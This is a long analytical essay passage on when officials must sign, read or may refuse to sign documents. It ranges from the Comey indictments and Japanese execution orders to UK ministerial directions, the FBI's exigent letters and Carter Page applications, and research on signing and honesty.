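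The first argument is good. The defendants did not dispute that Bondi could have appointed Halligan as a prosecutor by another route, and Bondi could have signed the indictments herself. So the career prosecutors had no real legal veto, and the department lost because it chose its substitute signer carelessly. The claim that Bondi in effect signed the indictments is much weaker. A prosecutor who signs before the charges are filed can still change or drop them, but Bondi adopted finished indictments that defendants were already challenging.

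A three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, heard the case on 15 September 2026. Henry Whitaker, the Bondi adviser who had reassured Reuveni, argued for the department. He called the problem a mere "error in the title", according to Naham (2026) in *Appeals court mentions Judge Cannon as Trump DOJ tries to revive Comey*. The Daily Beast's *Goon Grilled by Judges Over Trump's Beauty Queen Prosecutor* reports that Judge Henry Floyd asked how Halligan differed from "a man on the street". Foretek (2026), in *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*, thought two of the three judges seemed to agree that Halligan's appointment had doomed the cases. No ruling had been reported by late November.

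The department has not easily replaced the lost indictments. Its renewed efforts to indict James failed. It has since brought a separate case against Comey over a photograph of seashells, and in October 2026 it began a third, over a 2016 news leak, by filing an information. A willing prosecutor can sign this kind of charging document without asking a grand jury. KSL's *Judge puts off decision in Comey case as prosecutors pursue new indictment* explains that prosecutors normally use one when a defendant has waived the right to a grand jury, which Comey had not. They filed this one just before the time limit expired, to gain time to seek an indictment. Comey's lawyers say it is invalid because no grand jury was asked.

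The Supreme Court may soon decide how freely an Attorney General can install a chosen signer. In August 2026 another appeals court ruled that the department could not make Sigal Chattah the acting U.S. attorney in Nevada by naming her the office's deputy after the top job became vacant. *Supreme Court to Weigh Chattah's Fight to Lead Nevada Prosecutors* (Sheehan, 2026) reports that the justices were due to consider on 4 December whether to take that case and a similar one from New York. The department says that administrations of both parties have used the method for 25 years. In the New York case, the unlawful appointment affected subpoenas to Letitia James rather than an indictment, according to CBS News' *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed*.

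### How many people have to refuse?

Suppose a superior wants a signature on a dubious motion, and each lawyer who may sign it would refuse with probability 0.8, whatever the others do. If only one lawyer may sign, the motion fails with probability 0.8. If any of 24 lawyers may sign, it fails only when all of them refuse, which has a probability of 0.8^24, or about 0.005 (once in 200 attempts).

Requiring two signatures helps a little. The motion then fails if nobody is willing or if exactly one person is:

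0.8²⁴ + (24 × 0.2 × 0.8²³) ≈ 0.033

That is still only about one time in thirty. For 24 lawyers to have an even chance of blocking a motion that needs one signature, each would have to be about 97% likely to refuse.

The refusals would still create problems for the superior. If he asks the lawyers one at a time, he will get about four refusals on average before someone agrees. Each refusal could lead to a resignation letter, a leak or a lost day, and a lost day matters when a time limit is about to expire, as it was in Comey's case.

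Real colleagues do not decide independently, and this can make a block much more likely. Five lawyers who ran or worked in the Public Integrity Section resigned on the same day over the Adams motion. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the whole office agrees to refuse, and its members otherwise decide separately as before, the chance of a block rises from about 0.005 to just over 0.1.

Pressure on a group can instead produce a signature, because a superior who threatens everyone gives each person a reason to sign that has nothing to do with the document, which is to protect the others. One lawyer in the Adams case reportedly signed for this reason. Even if all 24 people in a group think a motion is wrong, the superior needs only one who would rather sign than see colleagues lose their jobs.

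The superior can also bring in a signer from outside the office. After the office's head had gone, Bondi brought in Halligan, who was not one of the career prosecutors who had sided against the charges. As long as the law lets the superior add new signers, no fixed number of refusals is sure to prevent a signature.

### Japanese execution orders

When the law requires a non-delegable signature, only one office-holder can sign, so the decision rests with that person. Under Article 475 of Japan's Code of Criminal Procedure, the authorities may hang a condemned prisoner only on the order of the Minister of Justice. The article sets a deadline of six months from the final judgment for the minister to give the order, not counting time spent on requests such as those for a retrial or a pardon, but prisoners usually wait for years.

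Megumu Sato, a Buddhist priest who was justice minister in 1990 and 1991, refused to sign any execution orders. Japan executed nobody between November 1989 and March 1993, but Sato was minister for less than a year of that time, so his refusal explains only part of the gap. Seiken Sugiura told reporters when he took office in October 2005 that he would not sign. He withdrew the remark almost at once, saying he had described his personal feelings and not the duties of the post. He left office eleven months later without signing an order.

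Both men stopped executions for as long as they were minister, which no single prosecutor in a large office could have done, but neither could bind the next minister. Sugiura's successor, Jinen Nagase, ordered four hangings that took place on 25 December 2006.

Kunio Hatoyama, who followed Nagase, supported the death penalty but disliked having to order it. In September 2007 he suggested that executions should proceed automatically, without the minister's signature, arguing that no minister wanted to sign and that the law already set a deadline. He had a point about fairness, since a prisoner's life could depend on the conscience of whoever was minister that year. But under his proposal nobody would have had to look at a case one last time and decide. Japan kept the signature, and Hatoyama ordered thirteen executions in less than a year.

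Opponents of a policy sometimes sign too. Keiko Chiba, a long-standing opponent of the death penalty, ordered two executions as minister in July 2010 and attended them. She said she wanted to see for herself what she had ordered, and afterwards let journalists into the execution chamber in Tokyo. Having to sign in person evidently made her confront the act without leading her to refuse.

### King Baudouin and the abortion law

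In 1990 Belgium's parliament voted to legalise abortion under certain conditions. A Belgian bill becomes law only when the monarch signs it, and by convention the monarch always does. King Baudouin, a devout Catholic, wrote to the prime minister, Wilfried Martens, that he could not sign this one. He believed signing would make him partly responsible for it. He asked the government to find a legal way for the law to take effect without him.

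The ministers used a constitutional clause meant for a king unable to reign, such as one gravely ill or a prisoner of war. They declared Baudouin unable to reign, exercised his powers collectively, and signed the law themselves on 3 April. Two days later parliament voted to restore him, with many members abstaining and none voting against.

Baudouin objected mainly to his own part in the act, more clearly than any of the American officials did, since he asked for the law to proceed under other names. But his signature would not have certified anything, not even that the bill was wise or moral, and Belgians generally understood that the king had no real choice. He still felt that signing would make him partly responsible, which shows that people may refuse to sign even when the signature asserts nothing false.

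The obvious objection is that the ministers had to pretend Baudouin was unable to reign. He was healthy and in Brussels, and was unable only to sign this law. A government willing to stretch "unable to reign" that far could also bypass a king who was resisting something worse.

Luxembourg solved a similar problem by changing what the Grand Duke's signature meant. In 2008 Grand Duke Henri said that his conscience would not let him approve a law permitting euthanasia. Parliament then amended the constitution so that the Grand Duke no longer "sanctions" laws but only promulgates them, which means formally announcing that they are in force. He continued to sign laws, but his signature no longer implied that he approved of them.

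### Accounting officers and ministerial directions

Britain has a regular procedure for officials who will not take responsibility for a minister's spending. Each government department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses public money. The Treasury's handbook, *Managing Public Money*, tells accounting officers to check that spending has legal authority, meets proper standards of conduct, offers value for money and can work in practice.

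If a proposal fails one of these tests and the minister still wants it, the accounting officer asks for a written direction. The minister gives the order in writing, and the officer carries it out. The minister is then answerable for the decision, and the officer sends the papers to the head of the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament.

In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the accounting officer at the Home Office, asked for a direction on the government's plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. He told the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, that he did not have enough evidence that the plan would deter enough people from crossing the Channel in small boats to justify its cost. Patel gave the direction. The Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful in November 2023, and a new government cancelled it in July 2024. By then it had cost about £700 million, and four volunteers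 had gone to Rwanda.

Accounting officers requested an unusually large number of directions in 2020, when ministers were approving pandemic schemes too quickly for anyone to establish whether they were good value. Most of these requests were not protests, since an official could think a scheme sensible in an emergency and still be unable to say that it passed the usual tests.

A ministerial direction shifts responsibility to the minister but does not make an unlawful payment lawful. In 1991 Tim Lankester, who ran Britain's overseas aid department, obtained one before paying for the Pergau dam in Malaysia, which his economists considered a very poor use of aid. His objection put the officials' doubts on record but did not stop the dam. Campaigners sued the government, and in 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful because the project was economically unsound.

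### Certifying officers

Under 31 U.S.C. 3528, an American certifying officer must personally repay an improper payment, and so has a stronger reason to refuse than a British accounting officer. A certifying officer who is in doubt may ask the Comptroller General for a decision before certifying.

However, more than one person can sign. Under 31 U.S.C. 3325, the head of an agency may certify a payment personally or authorize another employee in writing to do it. A superior who is refused can therefore look for somebody else, but the substitute takes on the same liability. Holding each signer liable is a sensible way to protect a signature that many people could give. In the example of the 24 lawyers, a rule that raised each person's chance of refusing from 0.8 to 0.97 would raise the chance of a block, which requires all 24 to refuse, from one in 200 to about one in two.

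The same liability can make officials too cautious. An officer who might have to repay $40,000 gains nothing personally by approving a proper payment quickly, so some will delay payments that are merely unusual. Officers can ask for a ruling in advance and seek relief after an honest mistake, which reduces this problem.

### Refusing to certify a valid election

Officials can also withhold a signature to block something lawful. In June 2022 the three county commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify the results of a primary election. They said they distrusted the voting machines but had no evidence of a miscount. Without their certification the county's results could not become official, and the winners might have been left off the November ballot.

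New Mexico's secretary of state asked the state's Supreme Court to intervene, and within days of the refusal the court ordered the commissioners to certify. Two of them complied. The third, Couy Griffin, voted no again and said he based his vote on gut feeling, not evidence or facts.

Griffin's sincerity doesn't matter here. Donoghue refused to sign Clark's letter because he knew what the investigators had found, whereas the commissioners had no specific reason to think the count in front of them was wrong. The commissioners' task was also narrower than an Attorney General's. State law allowed them to have discrepancies in the returns corrected, but not to withhold certification because they disliked the machines.

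A court could order the commissioners to sign because they had a clear legal duty to do so. But it could not have ordered Comey to certify the NSA programme in 2004, since no statute required the certificate and its truth was in dispute. It would also have been wrong to order the commissioners to certify without checking if they had found, for example, that one precinct reported more votes than voters.

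### Which way round is best?

Finding a substitute is the quickest way around a refusal, and often the worst. The superior chooses someone who is willing to sign but may know less than the person who refused. Halligan, for example, had three days between her appointment and the Comey indictment. The Adams motion was better in one respect, because Bove signed it himself and defended it in court.

Replacing the office-holder takes longer and attracts more attention. Trump had to force out a U.S. attorney publicly, and in 2021 he gave up on replacing Rosen when he learned how many people would leave. Replacement is legitimate if the official is neglecting a duty, as Sugiura arguably was. It is much less defensible if the official has correctly pointed out that a statement is false, because the successor would be signing the same false statement.

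Ratification is attractive because it puts a senior official's name on the act, but the official signs too late to influence it. Ratification is suited to correcting minor defects in work that other competent people have already checked.

A written direction is the fairest method for disputes about policy, because the person who wants the act takes responsibility before it happens and the objection stays on file. A direction cannot settle a dispute about facts, but the British procedure avoids this problem because the official never has to say that a poor scheme is good value. Bush could have done something similar in March 2004 by omitting the certificate instead of having Gonzales sign one.

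Abolishing the requirement makes sense if the signature has become a formality, as the Grand Duke's had. But it is dangerous to abolish a signature like the Japanese minister's, which is the last point at which a named person must decide whether to go ahead.

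## Must officials read what they sign, and do they?

The law usually requires the named official to make the decision, but only sometimes requires that official to study the papers behind it. American and British courts have demanded personal attention mainly when a decision resembles a court ruling or takes away someone's liberty. In practice, officials often rely on their staff's word when they sign. The US Justice Department's inspector general has documented two episodes at the FBI in which people signed false statements without realizing they were false.

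### The Morgan cases

In June 1933 Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Agriculture, signed an order limiting what firms at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for buying and selling livestock. The firms sued, alleging that Wallace had signed without hearing or reading any of the evidence and knew about the case only from talking to his staff. The statute allowed him to set rates only after a "full hearing".

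The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that the order was invalid if the allegation was true. "The one who decides must hear," Chief Justice Hughes wrote. Whoever made the findings had to weigh the evidence personally, although assistants could investigate, an examiner could take the testimony, and "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse it. The department had instead let an acting secretary hear the oral argument while Wallace, who had not heard it, took responsibility for the order.

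Wallace then explained in court what he had done. The file held about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics, and he had looked into it from time to time to get a general idea of it. He read the firms' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument at home. He also discussed the case with the Bureau of Animal Industry, whose staff had drafted 180 findings for him. He changed a few rates, accepted the rest, and described the order as his "own independent reactions" to what the bureau had found.

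Many conscientious officials would treat a file that size in much the same way. The U.S. Supreme Court still struck down the order in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), though it assumed that Wallace had understood the evidence well enough. The main fault was that the bureau that drafted the findings had also argued the government's side, and the firms did not see the draft until Wallace had signed it. When the government asked for a rehearing, the Court gave the stricter reason that Wallace had not based the findings on his own consideration of the evidence. It did not say how much reading would have been enough.

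Wallace reopened the case and in 1939 set rates for the disputed years at the same level as before. The firms' lawyers had him testify again and asked how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new rates. Justice Frankfurter wrote that Wallace "should never have been subjected to this examination", because nobody may question a judge that way. Courts have since allowed such questions only after a strong showing of bad faith.

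An official in Wallace's position therefore has a duty to consider the evidence, but the people affected can rarely find out whether he did. The government defended this result in 1936, warning that regulators would be paralysed if anyone who lost a case could question them about how carefully they had considered it. That fear is reasonable, but restricting such questions makes the duty depend largely on the official's conscience.

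Hughes also limited the duty to proceedings that resemble a trial, which he contrasted with ordinary executive action. These cases did not oblige Ashcroft to study the NSA's activities before certifying them.

### Carltona and Gerry Adams

British law assumes that ministers cannot do everything themselves. In 1943 a company called Carltona objected that a civil servant had requisitioned its factory without the responsible minister ever considering the matter. Lord Greene rejected the complaint in the Court of Appeal, saying that ministers have so many functions that "public business could not be carried on" if they had to attend to each one. Under the Carltona principle, officials may use a minister's powers in the minister's name, and the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. The clerk with the bus-route file could probably have made the decision as well as drafted the letter.

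The UK Supreme Court enforced the principle's limits in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). In July 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. Adams tried to escape twice, and in 1975 he was sentenced to prison for both attempts. Under the law at the time, the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland could make a detention order if it appeared to him that someone was suspected of terrorism. A separate paragraph allowed either the Secretary of State or a junior minister to sign the order.

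Both sides assumed that the Secretary of State, William Whitelaw, had never considered Adams's case himself. Lord Kerr, writing for a unanimous court, held that the junior minister could sign the order but could not make it. The detention was therefore unlawful, and the court quashed the convictions.

Lord Kerr relied mainly on the wording, since Parliament would have had little reason to treat making and signing an order separately if the same junior minister could do both. He also considered the gravity of the power and the fact that Whitelaw could have handled the work. Merlyn Rees, who took over the post in March 1974, considered every detention order personally. But in an earlier case, judges had let junior ministers decide how long life prisoners must serve before anyone considered their release. There were 274 such decisions in 1990 alone.

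Courts are therefore more willing to require a minister's personal attention when there are few enough decisions for the minister to have time for each. This is practical, but it means that a government may weaken the protection by using a serious power more often.

Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling went. Daly (2020), in *Escape from Carltona?*, thought Lord Kerr had cast doubt on whether the Carltona principle still applied. The barristers at Landmark Chambers suggested that departments might have to stop presuming that, unless a statute clearly said otherwise, officials could act for ministers. Policy Exchange's *The Supreme Court’s misunderstanding in the Gerry Adams case* (2020) attacked the factual basis of the ruling and pointed out that the judges never identified the minister who signed.

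In 2023 Parliament passed a law that treated detention orders like this one as valid and blocked compensation claims. A Northern Ireland judge ruled in 2024 that those parts of the law were incompatible with human rights law. In October 2025 the government introduced a new bill to restore the Carltona principle for the old orders.

### Presidents and the autopen

The US Constitution says that a president who approves a bill "shall sign it", and in 2005 the White House asked whether a subordinate could put the president's name on the bill for him, for example with an autopen, a machine that reproduces a person's signature. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the President May Sign a Bill by Directing That His Signature* (2005) concluded that this was allowed. It relied on a rule from English cases of the 1600s and early 1700s, under which people sign a document if they direct someone else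 to write their name on it. But it also concluded that the president could not delegate the decision to approve the bill. The junior minister in the Adams case could likewise supply the signature but not make the decision.

President Obama used an autopen in 2011 to sign an extension of the Patriot Act while he was abroad, according to TRT World's *Can Trump overturn Biden's pardons if they were signed by autopen?*. Pardons need even less formality. PolitiFact cites a 1929 Justice Department memo stating that the document given to a pardoned man "need not have the president's autograph".

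In March 2025 President Trump declared several of Joe Biden's pardons void because Biden's staff had used an autopen and Biden "did not know anything about them". TRT World's *Trump declares Biden's autopen-signed pardons 'void'* reports that Trump also conceded that a court would have to decide. Biden replied, "I made the decisions during my presidency," in a statement quoted in Colorado Politics' *DOJ quietly closes autopen investigation targeting Biden and aides* (2026).

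Trump ordered an investigation in June 2025. The following March, CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* reported that prosecutors had dropped it because they could not find "a legal hook". In *Justice Department autopen investigation isn't over yet, official says* (Rabinowitz and Reid, 2026), a senior official disputed this and said prosecutors were still examining whether aides had used an autopen for acts Biden had not authorized. But he also said he didn't think "smart people in the room" believed a president could not use one for pardons.

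Trump's pardons briefly caused a similar argument in November 2025, when copies appeared online with identical signatures and the Justice Department replaced them. The legal historian Frank Bowman told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2025), that the re-signing was "rather silly", because a pardon is valid if the president intended to grant it. The law professor Brian Kalt told PolitiFact that to defeat one of Biden's pardons in court, the government would have to prove that Biden had not authorized it. Bowman thought trying to prove this was hopeless, since Biden says he authorized the pardons.

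The harder problem is how specific the president's decision has to be. On 17 January 2025 Biden commuted the sentences of nearly 2,500 people. He and his aides later told the New York Times that he had approved the standards for choosing large groups of prisoners, but not each name. Schemmel (2026), in *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting*, describes e-mails in which Justice Department staff tried to interpret and correct grants that had not gone through the office that normally vets them. Signing by hand would not have solved the problem. A president who gave each of 2,500 prisoners one minute would need about 42 hours and would learn very little about any of them.

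None of these authorities makes reading a general condition of a valid signature. Under Carltona, the named official often need not even make the decision. Under the autopen opinion and *Adams*, the official must make the decision, but somebody else can sign. Only the Morgan cases require the decider to consider the evidence, and they allow the decider to rely largely on a good summary. Rule 11 requires more of a lawyer who signs a routine motion, because the lawyer certifies having made a reasonable inquiry.

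### The FBI's exigent letters

Between 2003 and 2006, an FBI unit in Washington obtained telephone records by giving phone companies a one-page form later known as an exigent letter. The Justice Department's inspector general reported on the practice in 2007 and, at much greater length, in 2010. He counted more than 700 letters, covering over 2,000 telephone numbers.

The standard text said that the FBI needed the records because of "exigent circumstances", meaning an emergency, and that "subpoenas requesting this information have been submitted to the U.S. Attorney's Office". In many cases there was no emergency, and in most there was no subpoena request. The unit had copied the form from the FBI's New York office, which had used it after the September 11 attacks, when prosecutors there generally did follow up with subpoenas.

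Supervisors, agents and analysts signed the letters, often without seeing documents that confirmed the emergency or tied the request to an open investigation. Their explanations to the inspector general varied. Some had got the form from colleagues, some assumed the FBI's lawyers had accepted it, and some thought someone else was handling the legal paperwork.

A signer who read the second sentence could have quickly discovered the problem by asking a colleague whether they had sent the subpoena request. The false claim was unnecessary in a real emergency, because federal law let phone companies hand over records voluntarily when someone's life was in danger. An honest letter could have described the danger and asked for help.

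In 2006 the FBI issued eleven "blanket" national security letters, largely to supply legal authority for records it already had. National security letters are demands for records that certain senior officials can issue without a judge's approval, and these eleven covered 3,860 telephone numbers. Senior counterterrorism officials signed them, but as with Bondi's attempt to ratify the Comey indictment, the signatures came too late for the signers to prevent anything. The inspector general found that all eleven letters broke the governing statutes, FBI policy or both.

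### The Carter Page applications

Unlike the exigent letters, which were routine paperwork, the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page were among the most sensitive it had ever made. Page had advised Trump's 2016 campaign, and the FBI suspected him of working with Russia. It applied to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court four times between October 2016 and June 2017. In December 2019, the inspector general reported seven significant errors or omissions in the first application and ten more in the renewals.

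Several of them made Page look more suspicious than the evidence justified:

- The FBI did not tell the court that another US agency had approved Page as a contact from 2008 to 2013, and that he had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers.
- It overstated the record of Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose reports on Trump were central to the case. It said that his earlier work had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings", wording that the agent who dealt with him had not approved.
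- Steele's main source told the FBI in January 2017 that Steele had misstated or exaggerated some of his information. The later applications did not disclose this.

The statute divides responsibility among the signers. An FBI agent swears to the facts. The FBI's director, or another senior official, certifies what the surveillance is for and that ordinary methods would not obtain the information. The Attorney General or a deputy then approves the application as meeting the legal requirements. James Comey, by then the FBI's director, certified the first three applications, and his deputy Andrew McCabe certified the last. Sally Yates approved two of the four for the Justice Department, and Dana Boente and Rod Rosenstein approved one each.

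Yates, Rosenstein and McCabe told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2020 that they would not have signed if they had known what they later learned. Rosenstein added that the facts alleged in the application had appeared to justify it. Comey told Fox News in December 2019 that he had been "overconfident in the procedures" that the FBI and the department had built. In 2004 he had refused to certify the NSA programme after Goldsmith and Philbin showed him what was wrong with it, but nobody brought him a comparable warning about Page.

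Careful reading alone would not have protected these signers, because an application that leaves out a fact can look complete to everyone who reads it. Justice Department lawyers questioned the first application closely. They asked about Steele's possible political motives, and the FBI added a footnote saying that the person who hired him was probably looking for material to discredit Trump's campaign. But the lawyers could only ask about what they had been told.

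For the same reason, extra signatures added less protection than they seemed to. If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of catching an error, all five would miss it about 3% of the time. But reviewers who read the same document and rely on the same investigators may all miss the same omission. Each may also feel safer because the others have approved it.

One person in the chain, the agent who was going to swear to the last application, sensibly asked in June 2017 whether Page had ever been a source for the other agency, and he wanted the answer in writing. He got it through a colleague, the FBI lawyer Kevin Clinesmith, instead of directly from the agency. Clinesmith altered an e-mail from the agency so that it said Page was "not a source", and the agent relied on it. Clinesmith later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

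The inspector general blamed the managers as well as the investigators, and said he had received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. The Justice Department later told the surveillance court that at least the last two applications lacked enough evidence to justify the wiretap.

His follow-up work suggests that weak paperwork was common but errors this serious were not. He examined 29 other applications and eventually found more than 400 cases in which agents had not followed the FBI's rules for documenting facts. The department reviewed the same applications and found about 200 errors, but considered only two of them material.

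### How many minutes does each warrant get?

An official can have too many documents to sign to read each one carefully. In 2014 Theresa May, then Britain's Home Secretary, personally authorized 2,345 warrants and renewals for intercepting communications and interfering with property, according to a 2015 report by David Anderson, who reviewed terrorism laws for the government.

That year had 253 working days in England, so she dealt with about nine warrants on each of them:

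2,345 ÷ 253 ≈ 9.3

If she spent one hour a day on warrants, she had about six and a half minutes for each. At 250 words a minute, she could read about 1,600 words once in that time, with none left to think about them or telephone anyone. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken her an hour and a half every working day, and twenty minutes, more than three hours. She also had to run the police, immigration and counterterrorism departments.

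These averages are a little unfair, because renewing a familiar warrant takes less time than considering a new one, and officials summarised the applications for her. She may also have worked on warrants at weekends. But a summary saves time by omitting details, so the minister depends on its author to judge which ones she doesn't need.

When Parliament rewrote the law in 2016, it kept the requirement that the Secretary of State personally decide whether to issue an interception warrant. A senior official may sign the warrant if the minister cannot practicably do so. Except in urgent cases, a senior judge must now approve the decision before the warrant takes effect, usually on the basis of the same application.

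### Can a signer rely on staff?

Standard text contributed more to the FBI's failures than volume did. People stopped noticing what the exigent letter said, and a stock description of a source's reliability can go into an application without anyone checking that it fits. Seven hundred exigent letters in under four years is only about four a week, divided among several people, and the Page applications were unusual enough to get special attention. In both episodes the signers also had no separate source of facts and trusted the people who had prepared the papers. Ashcroft was in a similar position with the NSA certificates, since for most of the period he had only Yoo's description of the programme.

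Refusing to rely on staff would be a bad solution. Lord Greene was right that government depends on officials doing work in other people's names. Wallace could not have read 11,000 pages for each set of livestock rates and still run his department. His economists probably understood the cost of selling cattle better than he did, so his own conclusions might well have been worse. A Home Secretary who checked every warrant against the original intelligence would delay urgent ones.

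But relying on staff is reasonable only if someone has a way to find out when they are wrong. The signer could do some of this by sampling. Suppose a Home Secretary with 2,345 warrants a year picks one in twenty at random and has someone outside the team that prepared it spend an hour comparing it with the underlying records. This would take about 117 hours a year, or 28 minutes per working day. If 2% of the warrants contained a serious error that such a check would reveal, there would be about 47 bad ones, and the chance of the sample missing all of them would be roughly 9%:

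0.95⁴⁷ ≈ 0.09

The Home Secretary would still sign most of the bad warrants that year. But she would probably learn that there was a problem, and the staff would know that an outsider might check any file they sent her.

Another remedy is to hold the people who know the facts responsible for what they leave out. In March 2020 the surveillance court ordered the FBI agents and Justice Department lawyers who prepare its applications to state that each application fairly reflects all the information that might reasonably call its accuracy into question. An agent who knows of such information can no longer wait for someone to ask about it.

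## Does having to sign in person change what people do?

Having to sign may make some people a little more honest or careful, but the evidence is mixed, and the best-known finding has been discredited. Most of the research is about people filling in forms on which they can cheat for money, or accountants signing company audits.

### Signing at the top of a form

In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues published three experiments in the American science journal PNAS. They claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of the bottom. They theorized that signing first makes people think about ethics before they have a chance to cheat.

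In the first experiment, 101 participants had five minutes to solve 20 maths puzzles and earned $1 for each one they said they had solved. They threw away their worksheets, so they thought nobody could check, but the experimenters could identify each sheet. Participants then reported their earnings and travel costs on an imitation tax form. One group signed at the top, one signed at the bottom, and one did not sign. According to the paper, 79% of those who signed at the bottom had exaggerated their score, against 37% of those who signed at the top.

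The second experiment was similar but had only 60 participants. The third used data on 13,488 policies from a car insurer that asked customers for their odometer readings. Customers who signed at the top of the form reported driving about 2,400 more miles, or 10% more, than those who signed at the bottom, which the researchers took as a sign of honesty. Governments in several countries tried to apply the idea to their own forms.

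The original five authors and two others tested it again in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), which reported six new studies with 5,794 participants in total. The sixth repeated the first experiment with 1,235 people but left out the group that did not sign.

Cohen's *d* expresses each effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. A *d* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. In the 2012 paper, signing first reduced exaggerated scores by a *d* of 1.05 in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second. In the six new studies, the differences ranged from a reduction of 0.05 to an increase of 0.11, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The repeat of the first experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10,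 so it would almost certainly have detected one near 1.05.

### The fabricated data

While preparing the new paper, the researchers noticed in the insurance data that, before the experiment began, customers in the group that would sign at the bottom had driven about 15,000 miles more, on average, than those in the other group. With thousands of customers in each group, random assignment should have made the averages nearly equal. The researchers suggested that the assignment had gone wrong, and put the data online.

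In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspect research, published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data. In the data, customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000 or 500, and none had driven more than 50,000. People who write down a mileage by hand often round it, but the new readings showed no sign of rounding. Half of the original readings for customers' first cars were in a different typeface from the rest, and seemed to be copies of the rest with a random number of up to 1,000 miles added. The bloggers could not tell from the data who had done this.

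One of the original authors said in a statement quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that he and two co-authors had asked PNAS on 22 July 2021 to retract the paper. The journal retracted it that year. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*, the retraction notice credited the bloggers' evidence.

In 2023 the same bloggers alleged in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* that a different person had tampered with the first experiment. Eight rows of the spreadsheet were duplicates or out of order, and they showed a very large effect in the predicted direction. Traces in the file suggested someone had moved several of these rows by hand from one group to another. Francesca Gino, the co-author who had handled that experiment's data, sued the bloggers and Harvard University, her employer.

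### Signing compared with not signing

The failed replications refuted a claim about where on a form people should sign. They did not show that signing makes no difference, and Kristal and colleagues explicitly declined to draw that conclusion. Most of their studies compared signing before reporting with signing afterwards, so everyone in those studies signed.

Few studies have compared signing with not signing, and their results conflict. In the first of the six new studies, participants rolled a 12-sided die twice and reported the total for a chance at a prize. An honest group would have averaged 13. Those who signed first reported an average of 14.76 and the others 14.48, so both groups cheated a little and signing made no detectable difference. In a field experiment in Guatemala, adding a signature request before a tax form did not raise more tax. In an American field experiment, vendors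 declared higher sales when their form began with a signature request, but Kristal and colleagues had no further statistics for it.

*Collective Honesty?*, an experiment published in 2021, found a large effect. Only 2 of 20 people who signed at the top of a payment form exaggerated their score, compared with 9 of 23 who did not sign. But if one more signer had cheated, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

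Promises may work without a handwritten signature. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (2023) reports seven studies that asked participants to type a promise to give true information, and found a small improvement in honesty. Participants could skip the promise, though most typed it. Because typing a promise commits people to a statement without making their names public, this is weak evidence that making an assertion affects people even when nobody else will know who made it.

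### Audit partners in Britain and the Netherlands

Auditors resemble officials more than people solving puzzles for money do. An auditor gives an opinion on accounts that someone else prepared, relies on junior staff for much of the checking, and has a client who would like a favourable answer. A senior accountant called the engagement partner leads each audit, but in many countries the partner traditionally signed only the firm's name.

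Britain began requiring audit partners to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li found in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013) that audits became better and more expensive afterwards.

Researchers cannot observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of manipulation in the accounts. One common measure uses accruals, the part of a company's profit that it has recorded but not yet received or paid in cash. A statistical model predicts how large a company's accruals should be, and a large unexplained remainder suggests that managers may have adjusted the figures. After the British rule took effect, unexplained accruals shrank. Companies also became less likely to reach an earnings threshold, which managers are often tempted to reach by manipulating the accounts.

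Comparing audits before and after a rule can mislead, because other things change at the same time. Carcello and Li therefore also compared British companies with similar companies in the United States and other European countries. This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose errors per audit fall from 10 to 7 in a country that adopts a signature rule, and from 10 to 8 in a country that does not. The first country would probably have improved by 2 anyway, so the rule gets credit for only 1:

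(10 − 7) − (10 − 8) = 1

The calculation assumes that both countries would have followed the same trend without the rule, and it is reliable only if that is true. Researchers usually check whether the countries' trends matched in earlier years, but they cannot be sure that the trends would have kept matching.

The Netherlands, which had no tradition of audit partners signing, also began requiring them to sign. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues compared Dutch audits before and after the change, and also compared them with British audits from a period when Britain had no such rule. They found no substantial change in quality.

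### The American naming rule

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American auditors, considered a signature rule in 2009, arguing that "the act of signing itself" would make partners feel more accountable. It compared the proposal to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes chief executives and chief financial officers certify their companies' accounts. Those certificates resemble the Attorney General's 2004 certificate more than an audit signature does, because executives vouch for information that their own subordinates produce. But the comparison does not show that certifying changes behaviour. Sarbanes-Oxley also introduced many other reforms, including the PCAOB itself, so any improvement in accounts after 2002 might have little to do with the certificates.

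Accounting firms opposed the signature rule. They said partners already cared about their reputations, and that personal signatures would expose them to lawsuits and lead to unnecessary checks. The regulator compromised by requiring firms, since 31 January 2017, to name the partner on a separate form, which they can file up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in an official filing. The partner still signs only the firm's name on the report.

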